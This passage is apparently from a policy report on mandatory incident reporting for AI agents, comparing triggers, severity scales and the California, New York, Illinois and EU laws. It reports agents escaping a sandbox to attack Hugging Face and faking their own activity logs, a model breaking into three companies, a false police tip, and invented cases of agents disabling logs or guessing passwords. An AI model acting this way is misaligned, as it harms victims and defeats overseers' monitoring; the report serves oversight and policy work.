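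SAFE also has no safe harbour, a legal promise that a report won't bring punishment or be used as evidence against the company that sent it. An Nvidia vice president told Axios that SAFE was modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, but pilots who use that system get some protection from penalties, and SAFE has no power to offer any. The alliance is relying instead on security teams' existing habit of sharing information. Another Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", which is encouraging, though companies had nothing to lose yet. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still lists SAFE as a request for comments.

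### Harm, boundaries and behaviour

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines AI incidents by harm. Pustozerova and colleagues summarise its definition as an event in which an AI system was involved and harm occurred, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or damage to property. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. An agent breaking into a company's systems and taking nothing would most likely be a hazard. These definitions are broad because they cover every sort of AI system and many countries use them for statistics. They were not written to specify when a company must report an event.

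Harm is nonetheless the most common trigger in law. It keeps the number of reports low and is easy to defend, since few people object to reporting a death, but it delays reports. Fischer and Presta observe that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition that state laws use. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) add in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that a developer may see the dangerous event but not the harm that follows. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the developer can see the theft but not what the thief does next, so a harm trigger would require it to report something it cannot observe.

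Gomez and colleagues would drop the harm requirement when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. They take the idea from the World Health Organization, whose member countries must report any case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads.

A boundary trigger requires a report whenever an agent crosses a limit, whether or not harm follows. It would have made the 2026 break-ins reportable on the day each company found them. It doesn't cover harm that an agent does within its limits. For instance, a hospital might let an agent adjust drug orders, and the agent might choose a dangerous dose that it had permission to choose. The trigger also works only if somebody has set limits. A law therefore needs a harm trigger as well.

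There could be many boundary reports. Uber's agent-monitoring system covers more than 200,000 sessions a day, according to NVIDIA. If Uber's agents crossed a serious limit as often as agents did in the runs Anthropic searched in July, about once in 23,500, Uber alone would have eight or nine reports a day, or over 3,000 a year. The true rate is probably much lower, because Anthropic's models had been told to hack and had fewer safeguards. But minor crossings are surely more frequent than serious ones, and Uber is only one of many companies.

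The earliest warnings come from behaviour, such as an agent lying to its testers or hiding its work. In May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff saw agents leaving each other messages. A rule that required reports of such behaviour might have prompted somebody to explain what the messages meant. But this trigger is the hardest to define, and it would produce by far the most reports, since testers set out to provoke deception and run the same test thousands of times. The developers that tested hardest would report most. They could cut their reports by testing less, and it would be a mistake for a safety law to create that incentive.

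Small events can also add up to serious harm. Gomez and colleagues cite the Grok chatbot, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised or intimate images an hour, none of which would have ranked as severe alone. Similarly, an agent's lie on one booking form is a nuisance, but repeated at thousands of clinics it could push patients in real pain down the queue. European rules require financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause and assess the total. Where harm is constant and has no clear beginning, Gomez and colleagues recommend treating it as banks treat fraud, by agreeing on categories, tracking the usual rate, and raising the alarm when that rate changes abnormally.

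### Grading severity

Nuclear regulators have graded events on a common scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), since 1990. It has seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima were both rated level 7.

Assessors consider the effect on people and the environment, the state of the barriers that hold radioactive material inside the plant, and how much of the plant's layered protection was left. An event can reach level 3 on the last of these alone. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. Nothing had leaked out of the plant, but the event was rated level 3 because so little protection against an accident was left.

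An INES assessor applying that reasoning to Google's case would ask what else could have stopped the model. Google was reassured that the model stopped as soon as it realised the companies were real. But if nothing else could have stopped it, every outside safeguard had failed and only the model's own decision prevented worse harm, so the event deserves a higher grade than the damage suggests.

INES works less well as a trigger for reporting. Japanese authorities rated Fukushima at 4, then 5, and raised it to 7 only about a month after the accident. American plants report events to their regulator under separate rules that list which kinds of events they must report, and the INES rating comes afterwards. An AI law should also require reports based on the kind of event and leave the severity rating for later, because a company in the first hours of an incident knows what its agent did but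 seldom knows how bad the consequences are.

Existing scales for rating computer and AI incidents would need adapting. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* rate incidents at government agencies by colour, starting with white for an inconsequential event. CISA can suggest that an incident is "major", but the affected agency decides. A central office for AI should be able to overrule a company's rating, since companies benefit from rating their own incidents low. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three classes for cases in which regaining control of an AI system is extremely costly. For the highest class, it considers shutting down power infrastructure. The incidents of 2026 would fall below the lowest class.

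### Prompt reports and periodic summaries

Two reporting tiers would keep the number of reports manageable. Companies would report the most serious events promptly and individually, and count the rest in a periodic summary.

The first tier would cover serious harm and any case in which an agent entered, damaged or took data from a system without the owner's consent. It would also include a short list of events that companies must report even if no harm follows. Gomez and colleagues list three such events: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. The list should also include an agent disabling its own monitoring, unless it did so in a test designed to provoke that behavior.

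The definition of a "serious" event needs numerical thresholds. California's law sets the threshold for some events at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which Gomez and colleagues consider clear but too high to catch moderate cases. They prefer the European financial rules, whose thresholds include 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and losses above €100,000. Those figures would be a reasonable starting point for agents.

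The summary would give counts of smaller boundary crossings, near misses and worrying behaviour in tests, with the amount of agent use beside each count so that analysts could calculate rates. This largely removes the penalty for careful testing, because a thousand deceptive answers in one test become one line in a table. Companies could, however, hide important events in the summary. They should therefore file a single first-tier report for any group of events with a common cause, and one for any near miss that exposes a weakness other organisations probably share.

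### Eight cases

The whole scheme fits into five questions, which a company would take in order:

1. Did an AI agent's actions contribute to the event? If not, the duty does not apply.
2. Did the agent do anything on the short list? If so, send a prompt report.
3. Did it cause serious harm, or enter, damage or take data from a system without the owner's agreement? If so, send a prompt report.
4. Did it cross, or nearly cross, a limit that its developer, deployer or user had set or obviously would have set? If so, count the event in the summary. If not, no report is due.
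5. Does an event in the summary share a cause with others, or expose a weakness that other organisations probably have? If so, send one prompt report for the group.

Nobody has to establish what the agent intended or who gave it the idea. The table applies these questions and the three existing definitions to four real events and four invented ones. In the real trading-agent case, which comes from the OECD post, somebody reportedly used fraudulent prompts to make the agent transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet.

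| Case | Federal control incident | SAFE | OECD | Five questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini enters three companies' systems and stops (real) | Yes, unless its orders covered the targets | Yes | Probably a hazard | Prompt report |
| Agents file 20 incomplete visa applications (real) | Yes, if significant | Unclear, as the website was public | Hazard at most | Summary for the form in May; one prompt report for the 19 in August |
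| Coding agent deletes a live database on Replit (real) | Yes, if the customer's freeze counts | No | Incident | Prompt report |
| Fraudulent prompts make a trading agent send away 55.5 ether (real) | No, an adversary instructed it | Probably not | Incident | Prompt report, if the loss is serious |
| Agent books the wrong day at the dentist (invented) | No | No | Neither | No report |
| Agent falsely ticks the box for severe pain (invented) | Only if significant | No | Hazard, or incident if a patient suffers | Summary |
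| Hijacked agent also takes other patients' records (invented) | Only for the extra records | Yes | Incident | Prompt report |
| Agent on a routine coding job switches off its own log (invented) | Yes | Possibly a near miss | Hazard | Prompt report |

The three existing definitions fully agree only on the dentist appointment for the wrong day. SAFE works best for break-ins and poorly for almost everything else. Only the federal definition clearly treats the disabled log as an incident, but it excludes the theft from the trading agent, which would count as a cybersecurity incident instead. The OECD's definition covers that theft but puts the Gemini break-ins in the same category as a falsely ticked box on a form.

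The five questions also have weaknesses. Gomez and colleagues tested their eight-step procedure, which sorts incidents for an international response, on ten cases. The procedure classified five as needing escalation and two as alerts, and discarded the other three, including an alleged plot to make ricin. Any national procedure should go through a similar test before it becomes law, preferably with cases its drafters did not choose.

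Thresholds will also produce arbitrary results. The stolen ether was worth roughly $100,000 at the time, very close to the European threshold of €100,000. Because ether's price is so volatile, the same theft could require a prompt report one week and only an entry in the summary the next.

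## What existing laws require and what they miss

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require companies to report certain AI incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has required reports from developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. All four laws regulate the companies that build models, and three have reporting thresholds so high that the attack on Hugging Face probably doesn't meet them.

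### The four laws side by side

The three states use the same definition of what a developer must report. Under SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
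3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Behaviour in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat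 these definitions almost word for word.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

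| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
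| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same | Same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days |
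| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Same | Same | Officials must protect trade secrets and confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

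All three states also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports go to the appropriate authority for the emergency, such as the police. The information on Illinois's penalties comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. According to that summary, only the state's attorney general can enforce them.

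The state fines are small relative to developers' revenue. A "large" developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of its revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the EU maximum would be $300 million. Smaller companies that train a model above the computing threshold must also report in California and New York, but neither state's law sets a fine for those that fail to.

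State reports need to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description. California and New York also require them to state whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The EU code requires much more. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must report the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents they have missed. This monitoring may be more useful than any of the deadlines, because developers discovered most of the 2026 break-ins late.

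None of these duties applies to a business that only uses another company's model. If a travel agency's booking agent goes out of control, the agency doesn't have to report it, and the model's developer may never learn of it. California partly makes up for this by accepting confidential reports from the public through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the office only has to review reports from developers and can leave the public's unread.

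The AI Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in running power grids, would reach many more companies. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, and EU negotiators provisionally agreed on those dates in May 2026. The delay does not affect the duty on general-purpose models.

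### Why California did not count the Hugging Face breach

At a California State Assembly committee hearing on the attack on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". It is unclear from either remark which part of the law's definition the attack failed to meet, but the wording leaves only a few possibilities.

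The first three categories clearly don't apply. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

The fourth category requires no harm, so whether the attack must be reported depends on it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that the attack may satisfy some of that category's elements but probably not all.

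One element is that the behaviour must occur outside a test designed to elicit it. This exclusion applies only to the fourth category, and only when the test was meant to produce the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI was measuring whether its models could exploit software flaws, which is different from testing whether they would deceive OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena also think the attack arguably meets this element. The public broadcaster KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

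Deception was harder to judge in July, when they were writing. They noted that the agents might have used every available means to finish their task, and that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's investigation has since found that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local's summary. This is a clear example of deceiving a monitor. METR published the finding in late August, after Snow had testified.

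The remaining element is "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. They point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the damage it could do, and an intrusion with no injuries and limited costs is far from mass casualties. There is also a reasonable case that the incident qualifies, because SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control as two of the three routes to catastrophe, and OpenAI's agents did both. The law doesn't specify how much the risk must rise or what evidence would show it, so an official could reasonably decide either way.

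The developer first decides whether an event qualifies, which is a poor basis for a reporting duty because the developer has good reasons to decide that it doesn't. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often must investigate to establish whether a model was deceptive or the risk had grown, although reporting is meant to reveal such facts.

According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta either, or the takeover of the German website by OpenAI's agents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the office received no reports, that could mean nothing qualified or companies ignored the law, and outsiders cannot tell which. The office must publish an annual summary from 1 January 2027, but only with anonymised and aggregated information.

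California can act without a report. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack, but he could do so only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had already made the attack public.

### What OpenAI told European authorities

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack, according to GovAI. Such notices are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much OpenAI disclosed, or whether it formally reported a serious incident or informed officials as a precaution. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities but did not name them, according to KQED.

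The European and Californian outcomes probably differ because of the code of practice. Its category for serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks and doesn't require an injury. OpenAI linked its models to the attack on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July, four days after OpenAI told the public.

The AI Act alone might not have required a report. Its definition of a serious incident requires serious harm or disruption, and stolen credentials and copied code may not amount to "serious harm to property". Meta, which did not sign the EU's code of practice, could therefore argue that it did not have to report its Muse Spark model's hack of a company. The Act also may not cover models under test, because it regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and some of those involved in the 2026 incidents had not been released anywhere.

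### Google's break-ins and the false police tip

Two other cases from 2026 show how much depends on the laws' exact wording. RAISE and SB 315 were not yet in force when these cases happened, but the states share a definition, so the same answer applies to all three states' laws.

Nobody was injured when Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems, and the damage was slight, so the first three state categories do not apply. The fourth doesn't seem to either, as there is no sign that the model deceived Google. Google would therefore have had no duty to report under any of the state laws. It is less clear whether the EU code required a report. Unauthorised access to three companies looks like a cybersecurity breach, but the code covers only a "serious" one, and Google has argued that the intrusions did too little harm to warrant disclosure. If the breach was serious, Google had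 to report it within five days of learning in July that its model was involved.

The false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police was deceptive, but the fourth state category covers only deception "against the frontier developer", so lying to the police does not trigger it. The tip also fits no obvious category in the EU rules, because it caused no serious harm and breached nobody's computer security.

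The third state category might have applied to the tip if detectives had acted on it and someone had been hurt during an arrest, even though the model's behaviour would have been the same. That also assumes a false tip counts as "loss of control", which the state laws do not define. Lowering the damage threshold from $1 billion to $1 million would not cover the tip or the Google case, since neither caused much measurable damage. A boundary trigger would cover Google's break-ins, and the tip would at least appear in a periodic summary.

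### What GovAI and Carnegie recommend

GovAI's September brief notes that several jurisdictions already had reporting laws when the 2026 incidents happened, yet the public learnt of the incidents by other routes. It recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The state laws partly cover internal models, and they require large developers to send regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. But an incident inside a company has to meet the same high threshold as any other before it must be reported.

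GovAI also asks for more reliable ways of tracing an agent to the company responsible for it. Until OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, even a much broader reporting law would have produced an incomplete report at best. GovAI's other proposals include safe harbours, rules on preserving data and independent investigations. LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require a report but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence a company must keep.

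In November, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a longer study of how to put SB 53 into practice. The study presents the law as an answer to a dilemma about evidence. If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may already have happened. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence in the meantime by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasons for them, while the government checks their claims.

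By that standard, California still has much to do. Singer and colleagues want the state to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents, to strengthen its ability to evaluate models, and to decide early how officials should triage incident information. They are more sympathetic to SB 53 than GovAI is and call it a critical first step. Two of them have a professional interest in the law, since one now works at the Office of Emergency Services and the other at Anthropic.

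*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The disclosures of 2026 fit that description fairly well.

California officials have since accepted that the law needs to go further. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended expanding incident reporting, among other changes. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026). OpenAI, which opposed an earlier, stricter bill, now also wants the state to strengthen SB 53,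 according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web).

These are still proposals. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). So a broader reporting duty passed in 2027 might not begin until 2028.

### The case for high thresholds

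There are decent reasons for a high reporting threshold. A small office can read each report properly if it receives only a few. If Uber alone generated thousands of boundary reports a year, as the previous section roughly estimated it could, an emergency agency that mainly handles wildfires and earthquakes would soon stop reading them.

High thresholds can also make a reporting duty clearer and cheaper to meet. It is easier for a company to tell whether somebody has died than whether an agent exceeded its instructions, which it could argue about for months. SB 53's findings mention the need to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and paying a lawyer to assess every odd event would be a real expense for them.

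Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation, without halting a valuable technology. California also had a political reason to start small. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. But he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong, and that he had worked hard to produce a bill the governor would sign.

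The argument about volume is the strongest, but it supports sorting reports by importance, which a state could do by accepting periodic summaries of minor events. The argument about cost is weaker because a state report can fit on one page. Arnold and Llerena reasonably suggest that such light duties can cover a wide range of events, with narrow definitions kept for more demanding disclosures. The definition is also clear only where it counts casualties and dollars. Its fourth category is the only one that could give a warning before anybody is harmed, but lawyers could dispute nearly every phrase in it.

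The events of 2026 raise the most doubt about the plan to gather evidence first, because a law meant to inform policymakers early did not require a report of the year's best-known incident. Arnold and Llerena observe that if companies have to report only mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, the government will learn little it would not have known anyway.

From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which concern who is covered. This review doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to update that on its own initiative. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve, but that is only partly true of incident reporting. New York may find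 it easier to adapt. Its new office has rulemaking authority, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and must include any updates it recommends to the law in its annual report.

### What a federal duty would add

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models operate in those states as well as everywhere else. A federal law that only repeated them would add little.

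A federal requirement could add a single place where all the reports are collected. From January, a developer with a qualifying incident will have to report it to four offices in three states. Each state may pass incident reports to the federal government, but none has to. Arnold and Llerena write that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with threats to national security. They also question the limits in some state laws on sharing what companies learn about their internal models.

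A federal duty could also cover organisations that the state laws leave out, including businesses that deploy agents and testing firms such as Irregular. Congress could choose a reporting trigger that applies before anybody is hurt.

Whether a federal reporting requirement should also override state laws is a separate question. A bill called the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post warns that the bill has no severability language linking the federal duties to the override, so a court could strike down the federal transparency rules, perhaps on free-speech grounds, and leave the ban on state rules standing. Developers would then face neither federal nor state transparency rules. The post suggests that adding one sentence to the bill would fix this.

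Even a bill without that flaw could leave the country worse off. If Congress adopted SB 53's definition and blocked the states from going further, an attack like the one on Hugging Face might still not have to be reported anywhere in the United States, and California could no longer fix the definition. Replacing the state laws would also end enforcement by three state attorneys general, and no federal office has yet shown that it can do the job. Newsom wants Congress to treat the state framework as "a floor, not a ceiling", Newsroom America reports.

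The state laws already contain a remedy for companies' fair complaint about filing the same report several times. All three allow officials to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rule instead. If it breaks that rule, it also breaks state law, so the attorneys general keep their enforcement role. New York also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time, while California would accept a federal rule under which the state received no reports.

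The clause also covers guidance, so a state could give voluntary federal guidance legal force for companies that chose to follow it. A state is unlikely to do this with the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA unless its notification practice turns out to be as strict as the state deadlines. A binding federal duty with a lower threshold and a deadline of 72 hours or less would qualify much more easily. Congress could then leave the state laws in place, and a developer could satisfy all of them by sending one report to the central office and a copy to New York.

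## Choosing who reports and which federal office receives the reports

Even if one federal report could satisfy every state law, Congress would still have to decide which companies must send it and which agency should receive it. The state laws bind only developers, but most agents run at other businesses, in systems the developer never sees.

### What each party can see

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes between developers, inference providers (services that host and run models), deployers and users. OpenAI wants governments to require each of them to secure the systems it controls. A reporting duty could be divided the same way, with each party reporting what it observes in its own systems. The government has not yet settled this division, and after its May workshop NIST listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters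 that still needed clarifying.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually misses | Suggested duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests, and requests that customers send to models it hosts | Effects in customers' and victims' systems | Report |
| Cloud host | Which account ran the agent, when, and which addresses it contacted | The agent's instructions, which contracts often bar the host from reading | Pass on warnings and add details to others' reports |
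| Tool provider, such as a payment service | Each action the agent took in its service | Whether an agent or a person took it | Pass on warnings and add details to others' reports |
| Deployer | The agent's instructions, permissions and results | The same fault at other businesses | Report |
| Outside evaluator | Test records, often from several developers | Everyday use | Tell the developer at once; report faults that affect several developers |
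| Victim | The damage | Whose agent caused it | Report voluntarily |
| User | The request and the result | The steps in between | Complain to the deployer |

Lawmakers could easily overlook outside evaluators, but a firm such as Irregular may be the only party able to connect similar incidents at several developers. Confidentiality clauses may forbid a testing firm to tell the government about a fault that several customers share, so the law would have to override those clauses.

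Companies that are victims of an incident should face lighter reporting requirements. Many already have to report data breaches under other laws, and a second mandatory report would burden them even though they did nothing wrong.

Ordinary users seldom complain to governments. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a study by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites a European Commission poll in which consumers who had problems with products told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency only 10%. Deployers should therefore have to accept complaints and report the serious ones. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, already advises companies to set up channels for outsiders to report control incidents to them.

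### One incident at four firms

In this invented case, several companies each hold part of the evidence. A chain of dental clinics rents an agent from a software company to fill cancelled appointments. The agent runs on a cloud host's machines and uses a developer's model. One night it cannot find enough patients, so it guesses a default password on a dental insurer's website and downloads 4,000 patient records.

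The insurer notices a strange login and traces the address to the cloud host. The host sees that its customer, the software company, was using that address and forwards the complaint without reading the agent's instructions. The software company checks its logs, finds the download and discovers that its agents tried the same password while working for two other customers. The developer's monitoring has flagged some odd requests from the software company's account, but those requests don't show that any records left the insurer. The clinics know only that their appointments filled up.

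If the law required only developers to report, the central office would receive no report, or at most one about odd requests. If it required all four firms to report separately, the office could receive four reports with different dates and descriptions and count one break-in four times. If it required only "the responsible firm" to report, the office might receive nothing, because each firm could argue that another was responsible.

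A shared case number would solve most of this. The software company, which knows the most about the incident, would report first and pass the number to the others. The host would add the account and the times, and the developer would add the model version and the flagged requests. Each firm would still be responsible for reporting its own part, so none could skip reporting on the assumption that another firm had done it. The software company could also cover all three customers in one report, since the attempts had the same cause.

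The clinics could hardly analyse an agent's logs. A small business should be able to meet its reporting duty by telling its supplier about the incident in writing, if the supplier sends back the case number as proof that it filed a report.

Overlapping reports are useful when an office can match them. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports reached the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7% that other people had also submitted. Together the systems captured an estimated 91% of collisions. An AI office is unlikely to capture as large a share at first, because a misused password is much harder to notice than a damaged engine.

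### Models that anyone can download

Now suppose the software company had downloaded an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to run, and installed it on its own machines. The developer would have received no requests, so it would have had nothing to flag.

J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang wrote *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, in response to New York's RAISE Act. They argue that reporting should span the whole supply chain because developers cannot observe incidents involving open models. They also object to laws that cover a model only if its training used enough computing power, arguing that an agent's risk depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where it operates.

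Matias and Zhang's most worrying example comes from June 2026, when University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models on local machines could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. Matias and Zhang add that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments.

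This is a strong argument against a duty that binds only developers, but it is weaker support for the claim that a wider duty would catch the worst cases, because a criminal who releases a worm will not report it. For such attacks, the office would have to rely on reports from victims, cloud hosts and security researchers. A legal duty on hobbyists who run agents at home would be intrusive and nearly impossible to enforce.

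A workable rule would cover any organisation that supplies an agent to others or uses one in its business, whatever model the agent runs on, if the agent can spend money, change outside systems or read other people's data. That would include many small firms, such as dental practices. Matias and Zhang point out that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend infrastructure that makes reports cheaper to file. Lower filing costs would matter even more to small firms than to a company like OpenAI.

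### Regulators and agencies without enforcement powers

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and health care. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems and use the reports to hold companies to account. Agencies that don't regulate the industry tend to run systems for learning from incidents, where reports rarely lead to punishment. Few systems attempt both accountability and learning, because a company that expects a fine has good reason to say little.

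The best-known learning system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected more than two million reports since 1975. The FAA has it run by NASA, the space agency, which does not regulate airlines. NASA also runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of the country's 800 railway companies joined, and some later withdrew. Because NASA runs both systems, trust in the operator cannot explain the difference. Wei and Heim emphasise industry support, which the FAA had sought from the start. They doubt that AI developers would be as cooperative, because developers compete fiercely and disclose little about their models.

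Mandatory reporting seems to help. The Food and Drug Administration's main database gets an estimated 90% of its reports from manufacturers that are required to report. A study that Wei and Heim cite found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% after states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, possibly because the rule deterred careless practices. Regulators, however, may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad.

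These findings support dividing the work between two agencies. One without enforcement powers could collect and analyse the reports, while the other penalised companies that failed to send them. Companies would still report to only one office. The Coast Guard's National Response Center already handles reports of other hazards this way, passing pollution cases to the Environmental Protection Agency and railway accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration.

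### Five possible recipients

The main candidates to receive the reports are NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), CISA, the NSA, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and a new independent body.

| Recipient | Expertise | Legal powers | Trust | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Testing advanced models and writing standards | Cannot compel reports | Good with developers, as it doesn't regulate them | Small |
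| CISA | Attacks on computer networks | Subpoenas under a 2022 law on cyber incidents | Used to handling companies' confidential reports | Round-the-clock operations centre, but about a third of its workforce left in 2025 |
| NSA | Advanced hacking and foreign threats | None over ordinary companies | Limited by secrecy and its surveillance work | Large, but intelligence comes first |
| Department of War | Military uses of AI | Mainly through contracts | Suppliers may fear losing work | Large |
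| New independent body | Would have to hire it | Whatever Congress grants | Potentially the best | None yet |

Most earlier proposals chose NIST. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), written for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a voluntary reporting hub there. It cited NIST's experience with a national database of software vulnerabilities and compared the agency's position to NASA's in aviation. Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a similar case and noted that nearly 300 organisations had joined NIST's AI safety consortium.

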